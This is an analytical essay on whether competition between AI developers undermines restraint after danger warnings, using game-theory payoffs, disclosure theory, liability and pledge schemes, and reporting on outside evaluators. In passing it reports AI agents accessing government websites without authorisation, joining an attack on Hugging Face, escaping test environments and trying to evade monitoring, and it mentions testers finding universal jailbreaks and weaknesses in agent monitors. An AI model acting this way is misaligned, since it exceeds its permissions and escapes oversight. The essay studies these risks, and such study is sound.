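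Amodei argues that good practices also spread through hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has an interest in this account, but it is plausible because AI companies compete intensely for researchers. This probably works better for practices that take little time, such as publishing a risk report, than for stopping a training run. Competition for staff would have to be very strong to make a company give up several weeks of its lead.

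### Separating competition from other causes

The largest gap in this record is warnings that never became public. The Wall Street Journal first reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had been shelved, and Amodei's essay revealed Anthropic's limit on internal use. Outsiders have much less to notice when a developer dismisses a warning and launches on schedule.

This can make restraint look much more common than it is. Suppose developers hold back after ten warnings and deploy after ten others. If the public learns of eight of the holds and one of the deployments, developers will seem to have shown restraint 89% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. The cases above can therefore show that restraint happens under competition, but not how often.

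Publicity may also have influenced what the companies did. Beaumont notes in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI's September pause followed disclosures that its agents had visited government websites without authorisation. Those disclosures gave OpenAI a reason to look careful, whatever its view of the danger. They would also have made a second accident more damaging to the company, so the wish to look careful and the wish to avoid danger are difficult to separate even in principle.

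Governments also influenced developers' decisions. American officials had OpenAI restrict GPT-5.6 because, as Fortune (2026) wrote in July, they had concluded that its abilities were similar to those that led to the suspension of Fable 5. After that, a company considering a risky release had to allow for the chance that the government would delay it anyway, in which case the company would lose little by holding back voluntarily.

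Some of the delays also served the companies' own security, because a developer that pauses to stop thieves from copying its weights protects its most valuable property. Mathur reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. A company with no interest in public safety might have wanted to do the same.

A company preparing to sell shares has reason to launch impressive products, but also to avoid an embarrassing accident. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei announced the hold and the training delay. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company's valuation reached $2 trillion on the first day and later settled at around $1.3 trillion. OpenAI had postponed its listing until the following year but was raising money at a valuation of $1.25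 trillion when it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the company announced the delay. Investors might have thought that safety was good for business, or expected stricter rules to favour the largest companies. They may also have been reacting to unconfirmed rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, or to Amodei's essay, which said that the company was using Claude to replace software it had bought from others. One day's share price isn't enough to tell which of these reasons mattered.

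To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would need the companies' internal records of every warning, including those that caused no delay. Each record should include the strength of the evidence when it arrived, the launch date planned at that point, what the company did and when, and the company's own estimate, written at the time, of how soon a rival could release something similar. Researchers could then compare how companies responded to warnings of similar strength when rivals were close and when they were far behind.

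If developers hold back after 70% of warnings when rivals are far behind and 40% when rivals are close, a study would need about 84 warnings, half from each situation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. No single company is likely to have that many serious warnings about unreleased systems, so several would have to contribute cases.

An event that removes a competitor for reasons unrelated to its rivals' systems would show the effect of competition on testing better than an ordinary comparison. The suspension of Fable 5 was close to such an event. If competition shortens testing, OpenAI should have tested GPT-5.6 for longer after the suspension. But the government restricted GPT-5.6 in the same month, so either event could have caused a longer wait. A long power failure or a failed training run at a rival would be a better test,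 provided that the other developers heard about it quickly and regulators did nothing.

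## Telling rivals about a danger, and being believed

AI developers do not publish every warning they receive. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, independent researchers found more incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and they say the company had known about these and kept quiet. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* relays an Axios report that the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which a model had misbehaved, for example by escaping a test environment or trying to evade monitoring. Many of these cases were not public. Most had caused no known harm, but a rival with a similar model might still have wanted to hear about them.

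### Reasons to share a warning and reasons to hide it

Suppose Developer A's test raises a flag and its rival, B, doesn't know about it. B still puts the danger at 10% and will deploy regardless of what A does. A puts the danger at 31%, but because B will deploy anyway, A does best to deploy too, for a payoff of −2.69. If A could convince B that the flag was real, both could hold back and get 0. Being believed is therefore worth up to 2.69 to A.

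Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the pace of AI development, wrote that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made "pacing agreements between U.S. labs more viable". But in Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a warning can also speed up a developer that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's.

Sharing a warning also carries risks for a company. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it says companies fear that sharing information will lead to penalties from regulators, lost ground to competitors and legal liability. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno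 and colleagues (2026) add that a company may attract scrutiny just by admitting how much its models do without human oversight.

If the warning is weak, the developer may accept these disadvantages and gain nothing. At a likelihood ratio of 2, for example, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, so developer B deploys even if it fully believes developer A.

### When the rival suspects exaggeration

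A wants B to hold back even if there is no danger. If A's test is clean, deploying alone is worth 2.62 to A, while deploying alongside B is worth only 0.68. A false warning that made B hold back would therefore gain A about 1.9, and B knows this.

Suppose A reports every real flag but also invents one in 25% of the cases where its test was clean. B then hears of a flag for 85% of dangerous systems (the 80% that the test catches, plus a quarter of the rest) and for 40% of safe ones (the 20% that the test wrongly flags, plus a quarter of the rest). The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 2.1, and B's estimate of the danger rises to only 19% instead of 31%. This is below the 21% at which the trust dilemma begins, so B deploys regardless of what it expects A to do.

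| How often A invents a flag after a clean test | Likelihood ratio | B's estimate of the danger | How sure B must be that A will hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.0 | 31% | 23% |
| 5% | 3.4 | 27% | 36% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 25% | 54% |
| 15% | 2.6 | 22% | 81% |
| 25% | 2.1 | 19% | B deploys regardless |
| Always | 1.0 | 10% | B deploys regardless |

The break point is about 17.5%. It falls to about 9% if the developers are also slightly unsure of each other's estimates, so that a warning needs a ratio of 3.

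This distrust hurts an honest developer as much as a dishonest one. Even if A has never invented a flag, B deploys if it thinks a developer in A's position would invent one a quarter of the time. A then deploys too, knowing that the danger is 31%.

If A had nothing to lose by lying, it would lie every time. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard theory of cheap talk, meaning messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver can't check. Such messages can convey more when the two sides' interests are more closely aligned. In the illustration, A wants B to hold back regardless of what A's test found, so B learns nothing from an unsupported claim. If A and B sold to different customers, A would have no commercial reason to lie, and B could take a warning more seriously.

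A can also mislead B without inventing anything. Suppose A runs three independent tests and shows B a single flag if it gets any. The chance of at least one flag is 99% for a dangerous system and 49% for a safe one. If B knows that A picks its evidence this way, the likelihood ratio is about 2.0 and B's estimate of the danger rises to only 18%. Although the flag is real, it raises B's estimate slightly less than one that A might have made up. For B to give the flag full weight, A would have to show B the clean results too, or announce beforehand which tests it would run.

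*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines this kind of mistrust between two competing labs. Each lab has a private early warning system and decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. In the model, a lab that shares evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in all the evidence the labs share.

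The paper also finds what it calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system's present state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. The labs are so afraid of losing their position in the race that they set too high a threshold of risk for acting, and even compelling warnings don't get them to act together. Similarly, in the two-developer illustration, developers that expect each other to deploy will continue until the danger reaches 50%, although a danger of just over 21% could have led both to hold back if each had expected the other to do so.

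The paper's abstract gives neither the payoffs nor the size of these effects, so it is hard to judge how compelling a warning could be and still fail. The abstract describes a simplified procedure for scoring warnings, based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about AI scheming. If developers agreed on such a procedure before they had any results, they would be less able to choose the most alarming evidence afterwards.

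### Evidence that a rival can check

The same model implies that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. In the illustration, this is partly because checking deters lies. Suppose B has a chance v of exposing a false flag, in which case it deploys anyway and A loses K through damaged trust or lawsuits. A false warning is then worth

1.9(1 − v) − Kv

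to A. If K is 2, the chance of exposure has to be about half before lying stops being worthwhile. If K is 10, a chance of 16% is enough. If exposure costs A nothing, A may as well try.

Running another test is a poor way for B to check whether A lied about a flag. If A really got the flag, there is still a 62% chance that an independent test of the same quality comes back clean, because most first flags are false alarms. If A invented it, the chance is 78%. A clean second test is therefore very weak evidence about A's honesty, even though it is good evidence about the danger. Rerunning A's test on A's system would be a much better check, but few companies would give a competitor that access.

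A company that receives a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, can try it on its own model within minutes, so it doesn't have to trust the sender. But a claim that an unreleased model might help someone build a weapon is difficult to check from outside. A could help by sharing its test, which B could then run on its own system. If B got a flag, it would put the probability of danger at 31% even if it ignored everything A had told it.

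A warning that doesn't make B hold back may still be useful if it makes B test. Suppose B suspects that A invents a quarter of its flags after clean tests, and so puts the chance of danger at 19%. If B could test without fear of losing the market, a test would now be worth about 1.2 to it, compared with 0.34 before it heard from A.

A can also make its warning more credible by acting on it first. A developer that lied about a clean test to win the prize would lose that prize by holding back. If A visibly holds and B is convinced, B does best to hold too. If B isn't convinced, it deploys, and A gets −3.08 instead of the −2.69 it would have had by deploying alongside B. This extra loss is small compared with what A gains if B also holds, so holding first is worthwhile for A if the chance of convincing B is more than one in eight. Holding first makes the warning more credible only if A has something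 ready to release, because a company that is months from finishing its system gives up little by promising not to launch it.

The losses that discourage developers from sharing warnings can also make those warnings believable. If going public lowered A's payoff by 2.3, for instance, A would still do it with a real flag, because being believed would gain it 2.69, but not with a false one, which would gain it only 1.9. Protecting companies from every consequence of disclosure would therefore make warnings more common but easier to fake. It seems safer to protect them from penalties for honest reports while keeping the penalties for false ones.

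### What silence means

Developers want their rivals to take a danger seriously, but they usually want customers and regulators to think their systems are safe, so they are tempted to hide real warnings from customers and regulators.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers in 1981, showed why hiding bad news can fail when a company's evidence is verifiable and everyone knows the company has it. If five developers' tests put the danger from their systems at 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and none of them publishes, customers assume the average, 20%. The two safest developers then publish to show that they are better than average. Customers now assume an average of 30% for the other three, so the developer at 20% publishes, and then the one at 30%. Only the developer at 40% stays silent, and customers can infer its result.

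Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this chain can break if a company may have no evidence to publish. In the running example, suppose a developer publishes a clean result but hides a flag. What outsiders should infer from its silence depends on how likely they think it is to have run the test:

| Chance that the developer ran the test | Danger implied by silence |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 14% |
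| 90% | 25% |
| 100% | 31% |

A developer whose test raised a flag can stay silent and, if outsiders think there is an even chance that it ran the test, appear less than half as dangerous as it knows it is. Rivals find silence even harder to interpret. A developer that wanted to slow its rival down would have shown it a flag, so silence might suggest a clean test. But a developer more worried about its customers would have hidden the flag from everyone.

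A developer can avoid having bad news to report by not testing. Before any warning, a test was worth 0.34 to a developer without a rival, and it flags 26% of systems. If the law made every flag public, and the publicity reduced the developer's payoff by more than about 1.3, the average loss would exceed the benefit of testing and the developer would do better not to test. A developer that intends to deploy whatever the result has even less reason to test, because the result can't improve its decision and someone may later use it against the company in court.

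A duty to disclose can therefore reduce what anyone knows unless it comes with a duty to test. If everyone knows that a company has run a particular test, they can again infer something about the result from its silence. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model its framework covers, so outsiders can make this inference, at least about the dangers those evaluations measure. The inference is weaker for a deep dive, because outsiders may not know whether OpenAI has done one.

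### News of danger and news of capability

When OpenAI announced that Astra might have Critical hacking ability, it warned rivals of a possible danger but also told them that it had probably built an unusually capable model. The warning gives a rival with a similar system reason to be careful, but the news about the model's ability may make that rival hurry. Charnock and colleagues see a similar risk in reports on how companies use their own models. If a company revealed that it was moving much more computing power to internal work, competitors might feel they had to speed up their own automated research.

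Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study what happens when competitors learn about each other's capabilities. Their players are two states, and the model extends the one in *Racing to the precipice* by adding luck. A state's performance is again its capability minus its precautions, but how reliably the better performer wins now depends on a number m, which they call decisiveness:

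P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead in performance))

When m is low, a small lead makes little difference. When it is very high, the smallest lead is enough to win.

Suppose the two states are equal and know it. If one cuts its precautions, s, by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Balancing this gain against the added risk, as in the earlier model, leads to

s = 2 / (mη)

where η is the enmity between the states and s cannot exceed 1, which means full precautions. With an enmity of 0.9, this gives:

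| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a performance lead of 0.1 wins | Precautions (s) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 57% | 0.74 | 26% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 | 63% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 | 89% |

Suppose m is 6 but one state is ahead by 1, which is as much as a state could gain by dropping all its precautions. The leader takes full precautions, and the overall risk of disaster is only about 10%. Openness can thus reduce the danger by showing states that they are far apart, or increase it by showing them that they are close.

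Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness, m, is high. In their main example, the threshold is m = 6. States that do not know even their own capability are always at least as safe as states that know only their own, because a state that does not know its own capability cannot tell whether cutting corners would help it.

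This narrows the earlier result by Armstrong and colleagues, who modelled a race that the best-performing team always wins. When several companies sell similar models, a lead of a few weeks probably matters little, and openness about capabilities may do more good than harm. Openness would become more dangerous if companies came to believe that a small lead in automating AI research would decide who wins.

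Claims about capability raise the same problem of trust as claims about danger. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, hoping the United States would give up the race. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". But the Soviets offered no proof, and the Americans, thinking they might be behind, built missiles rapidly. When the United States discovered the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Americans might have avoided such a risky strategy if the Soviets had backed up their claims. A developer that exaggerates its model's power to make a warning sound serious risks a similar reaction from rivals.

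*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about openness. In its model, labs that publish every capability finding at once slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Openness means something different in the earlier model, where states learn how capable their rival is but can't use what it knows. Here, labs receive the finding itself, so discovering it first brings no lasting advantage. The paper acknowledges that real releases fall short of this because they come after a delay, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read the findings too. Publishing a dangerous capability would also give it to people who want to misuse it.

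### Trading knowledge for restraint

A developer that is ahead can also offer its rival a reward for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a bargain between two states. The state that is behind gives up pursuing the most powerful form of a technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The paper compares this bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power.

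In the model, research brings useful advances but sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one piece of its older knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing, or the laggard resumes its own research, both race from then on. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. The leader is sure to win, and both states suffer fewer accidents because only one is experimenting.

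Paying the laggard to stay out would be less reliable than sharing knowledge with it. If the leader paid all at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would eventually be so far ahead that it no longer needed to pay, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again.

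The gap between leader and laggard matters when winning is very valuable and the laggard would otherwise keep racing. In one example, a laggard one step behind refuses the deal because it has a good chance of overtaking. Both accept when the gap is two steps. The leader refuses when it is three or more, because the laggard is then too small a threat to be worth helping. But if accidents do enough harm, even a distant leader may share, just to stop the laggard from experimenting.

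A company that had found a fault in its system could offer rivals the fix on condition that they kept affected models off the market until they had installed it. The rival would have to wait only a short time, so this bargain would be much smaller than the one in the model and easier to accept. But a company with a good fix has a commercial reason to keep it to itself, because it could release a safe system while its rivals were still looking for a solution. Fear of antitrust action is another obstacle, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that it can deter labs from working together on safety even if it is unfounded.

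### What the existing channels have carried

The most developed information-sharing channel between competitors is the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary agreement of March 2025, which all its members signed. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* outlines the terms. The agreement covers ways of defeating a model's safeguards, attempts to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their tests and defences.

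This restriction reduces the risk that a warning will help a competitor. It can stop a company from training a more powerful model on shared data, but managers who learn of a rival's breakthrough will find it hard to ignore when deciding how fast to work.

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. *Frontier Model Forum*, a business-advice article and a weak source, relays Bloomberg's reporting that three of them have also shared ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models. This is mostly information that recipients can check for themselves and that helps all of them against a common adversary, so companies have least reason to hide or doubt this kind of warning.

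The Forum reports that sharing has led to concrete improvements in safety, but gives no figures and describes no case in which one member's warning made another hold back a model. Such a case might well be confidential. The Forum's list of members also does not include Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese company, though the Forum plans to invite other frontier developers to take part.

Incident reports go from a company to a government authority, so a competitor learns about the danger only if the authority passes the warning on. The Forum recommends that mandatory reports cover clearly defined incidents and that companies share near-misses and other early signs voluntarily. It argues that companies will share less with one another if doing so triggers a duty to report. This is plausible, but the Forum's members would be subject to those duties and have an interest in keeping them narrow. Its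 approach would also leave the sharing of most unconfirmed warnings voluntary.

Existing rules leave companies a good deal of discretion over what they disclose. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But according to Charnock and colleagues, neither that law nor the EU's code of practice specifies what information about internal use a developer should disclose.

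Public disclosure by one company may encourage others. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) notes that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, other AI companies came forward with incidents of their own. A company stands out less if another has already admitted a problem, so disclosures could come in waves, as withdrawals do. The other companies may also have started searching their records only after they heard about OpenAI's agents, in which case the disclosure prompted them to look for similar incidents, as a shared warning should.

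Outside testers can check a company's claims without competing with it. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of the filters that protect their models. The testers found several ways around the filters, including universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. The companies used the results to strengthen the filters. In another case, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

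In these cases the testers were helping a company find its own faults. To convince a rival, a tester would also have to confirm the warning to the rival or run the same test on the rival's system. The tester could do this without revealing how capable the first company's model was, and would gain nothing if the rival held back. The rival might therefore believe the tester even if it wouldn't believe the first company, provided the tester didn't depend on that company for money or access.

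Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Elon Musk has proposed that developers give one another early access to their models, so that rivals can look for security risks before release. Early access would bring a rival as close as possible to verifying a warning, but it would also show the rival how far ahead the developer was. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed that an industry-wide standards body test the models instead, which would keep more of that information from competitors.

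## Commitments, liability and common rules

After the weak warning, with a likelihood ratio of 2, even a developer that believes the evidence completely does better by deploying. Restraint then depends on a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that changes what will later be in a developer's interest. Some change the payoffs, and others change what developers expect of each other.

| Device | What it changes | Who enforces it | How it can fail |
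|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | The cost of a dangerous release | Courts | The company has nothing left to pay with |
| Collateral posted before release | The same cost, paid in advance | A regulator and an independent custodian | Nobody can post enough |
| Prize sharing | The cost of coming second | Courts, under a contract or treaty | The winner refuses to pay |
| Conditional pledge | The gain from releasing first | Rivals, by releasing in reply | Rivals notice too late |
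| Company safety policy | What rivals expect of the company | The company itself | The company rewrites it |
| Embedded evaluators | How soon others learn what a company is doing | Evaluators, through what they report | The company limits what they can see or publish |
| Common rule on speed | The gain from speeding up | A government | Secret work, or developers outside the rule |

### Liability for a dangerous release

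Suppose a developer whose system proves dangerous must pay a liability, L, on top of the loss of 10 that both developers suffer. After the original flag, the chance of danger is 4/13. If the rival deploys, deploying too is better than holding by

5/13 − (4/13)L

which is negative once L is above 1.25. Deploying alone was already a losing choice, so each developer now holds whatever the other does. The liability can be this small because, unlike the shared loss, it falls only on a developer that deploys.

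After the weak warning, a fixed penalty of 0.45 on any release is enough to make joint holding an equilibrium, and a penalty of 0.64 makes each developer hold back whatever any competitor does. Liability has to be 5.5 times as large to have the same effect, because a developer pays it only if the danger is real, which has a 2/11 chance.

| Evidence | Liability at which both can hold | Liability at which each holds regardless |
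|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Weak warning | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| One flag | 0 | 1.25 |
| Two flags | 0 | 0 |

A liability of 5 would therefore make both developers hold after any of these warnings but still deploy if there were no warning. Any liability between 3.5 and 8 would have the same effect, whereas a fixed penalty would have to be between 0.64 and 0.80. A regulator that is unsure of the right figure has more room for error with liability, since the expected payment rises with the danger. Liability also uses private evidence, because a developer that has secretly received a flag expects to pay more than one with a clean test.

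Relying on the developer's own estimate is also a weakness. A developer that ignored the flag and still put the danger at 10% would hold back regardless only if the liability were above 16. Courts can also weaken the incentive by splitting liability. If two developers both deployed and a court divided a single liability of 1.25 equally between them, each would do better to deploy alongside the other than to hold back. If victims had only an even chance of proving that a system caused the harm, the liability would have to double to preserve the incentive.

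### Collecting before the catastrophe

Liability is weakest for the worst disasters. A company bankrupted by a catastrophe cannot pay damages, and after an existential catastrophe there would be nobody to sue it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan proposes that the leading developer put money in escrow or a catastrophe bond before release. It would lose the money if it deployed without independent safety certification, whether or not a disaster followed.

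In his model, a private liability of 2D, twice the loss each player suffers, makes the leader wait as long as a planner who cared about both players would. For the flagged system, this liability is 20, or five times the prize. Half of it would stop the leader from making deployments that would lose it money even without liability. The other half makes the leader take its rival's loss into account.

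Tan describes the leader as losing its collateral on any uncertified release, but in his formula the leader pays only if the system is unsafe. A certain loss deters more than a possible one of the same size, so collateral of about 6.2 would deter release of the flagged system as much as a liability of 20.

He accepts that nobody could post collateral equal to twice the cost of global ruin, and expects the scheme to work best for severe but survivable failures, such as a breakdown of critical infrastructure. Smaller amounts would still raise the threshold for deployment. He argues that they would also deter existential risks, because the same misalignment could cause either kind of disaster and the developer cannot tell in advance which. This deterrent effect depends on the certification tests detecting the underlying fault. A developer that expects to lose everything by coming second may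 also think winning is worth the collateral.

### Sharing the prize

Sharing the prize reduces the pressure to go first because the developer in second place loses less. For the flagged system, under Tan's formula, the follower must receive about 43% of the prize for the leader to wait as long as the planner would. The required share rises towards half as the catastrophe gets worse.

A smaller share is enough in the two-developer game, where the developers would otherwise split the market. Suppose a developer that deploys alone must give a share of its prize to a rival that held back. Each developer then holds back whatever the other does, provided the share is more than 14% after the flag or more than 19% after the weak warning. Someone would have to decide which rivals qualified, since companies with nothing ready to release would also want the payment.

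A windfall clause avoids that problem by giving the money to good causes. Bova and colleagues add one to the model from *Racing to the precipice*, in which enmity measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. If enmity is 0.9 and the leading firm is ahead by 0.5, the leader takes 56% of full precautions without a clause. If the winner must donate half its prize, and firms value the donations at 80% of what the money would be worth to the winner, the leader takes full precautions. Its expected payoff rises from 0.56 to 0.90 and its rival's from 0.06 to 0.45, so both gain by signing. But if firms valued the donations at only 10%, the leader's payoff would fall to 0.34 and it would refuse to sign.

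Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm makes the sacrifice alone, though any firm can then block it by refusing. They find that firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, and rarely want to back out after learning who is ahead. Collecting the money is harder, because the winner might break its promise and, with profits on that scale, might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

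### Pledges that depend on rivals

A developer can also promise to hold back for as long as its rivals do. Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, quotes a market-leading company as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner". If several companies acted on such promises at once, they would create a coordinated pause.

Suppose the developers have received the weak warning and made a conditional pledge to hold, and each can respond when the other deploys. Deploying alone is worth 0.45, but if both deploy, each gets −1.18. If Developer A follows as soon as it sees B's release, B has the market to itself only briefly, so it gains by breaking the pledge only if its head start lets it keep at least 72% of the revenue it would otherwise lose to A. A's threat to follow is believable because following would be its best reply even without the pledge.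 A warning too weak to make developers hold when they choose simultaneously can therefore be enough when they can see and respond to each other's releases. Without any warning, B would need to keep only 11% of that revenue, so the pledge would be much more fragile.

This works better for releases than for training, because releases are public, while a developer can break a promise about training for some time before rivals find out. The company Lawfare quotes also said only what it expected to do, which gives its rivals less to rely on than a contract would.

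#### What company policies promise

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system. Like a conditional pledge, this clause could discourage the rival from going first. But if every developer had such a clause, one careless release could lower standards across the industry, even if that developer had only misread its own tests.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

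An unconditional promise is most useful in a trust dilemma. After the flag, a rival that is sure Anthropic will hold does best to hold too. After the weak warning, the same promise would let the rival deploy alone, leaving Anthropic with −1.82. The new policy avoids this, but it reassures rivals less when the companies are close together, which is when they need reassurance most. It may still reassure them enough after a warning as strong as the flag, because a rival then needs to be only 23% sure that Anthropic will hold.

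Critics see the change as part of a wider retreat. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, which includes the abandoned promise and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Dario Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model, strictly filtering biology questions and supporting export controls. These are evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts losses for safety, but they give rivals less certainty than a binding promise would, because Anthropic can weigh each new case differently.

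Even a clear policy needs someone to decide when it applies. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company appeared to have crossed it already. She based this on a METR investigation published in November 2026. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of where it stood relative to the threshold.

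### A common rule on speed

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan calculates how much a rule binding every developer might achieve. He models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each devote a fixed 5% of their computing power to safety research and divide the rest between serving customers and making their models more capable. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes all later models less dangerous, so a lab that advances more slowly has more of this knowledge when it reaches each level of capability. But it also spends longer with each dangerous model, which partly offsets the benefit.

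A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stands to gain. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. A one-year lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

Gan then asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before labs will accept it. Under a common rule, all labs slow down together and none falls behind, so each loses only by receiving its profits later, which he sets at 0.25%. A racing lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which triples the required reduction to 0.75%. Falling behind its rivals adds another 7.5 percentage points, for a total of about 8.3%, or 33 times the figure under a common rule.

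| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common rule's pace | 35% at its rivals | About 20 months for its rivals | 57% |
| Common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
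| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If one lab alone slows down, the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction if all three labs were bound to the same pace, though it would still be a large benefit to everyone else. But the model's formulas imply that the lab's own chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about one in a hundred, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

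The common rule with no limit on delay nearly halts capability research for more than five years. Gan chooses it to maximise the labs' joint payoff, which excludes customers' losses from slower progress and the public's losses from a catastrophe. The version with a 12-month limit may be a better guide to what governments would consider, but it leaves a much higher risk.

#### How far to trust the numbers

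Gan presents these figures as a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made in a worked example. He set the strength of competition so that racing labs would choose to put 50% of their computing power into research. His model therefore estimates how strong competition would have to be to explain that much racing, but is not evidence that competition is that strong.

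If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. If the full-speed chance is below about 11.8%, no strength of contest makes labs choose 50%. They would still race, because impatience and neglect of the danger to others would alone push them beyond that level. The calibration also fails if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. Surveys of AI researchers put the median chance of catastrophe at 5% to 10%, below the range in which the calibration works. Gan replies that the chance should be higher when one assumes a full-speed race, as his model does.

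In Gan's model, each lab chooses one level of research and keeps to it. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because no lab can threaten to speed up if another breaks it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that threat can make pacing last. Gan's result is better evidence against a promise that one company makes alone than against a conditional agreement that companies can monitor.

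### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Fortune lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's chief scientist among the signatories. That September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it.

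Evaluators can tell others sooner that a developer is racing, though they do not directly change what it gains by racing. This earlier notice makes a conditional agreement easier to keep. Only such an agreement could lead to something like Gan's common rule, and a company cannot make one alone.

METR's November report on Anthropic gives some idea of what outsiders could find out. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR interviewed staff and examined internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Donations fund METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations but depends on companies for access.

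Zvi gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which is so wide that this method might not reveal whether a company had halved its pace. The review also covered only some kinds of task and took up much of the few months that usually separate the leading American companies. Evaluators based permanently inside a company could report sooner, and the computing power used for research might be easier to measure than the models' rate of improvement.

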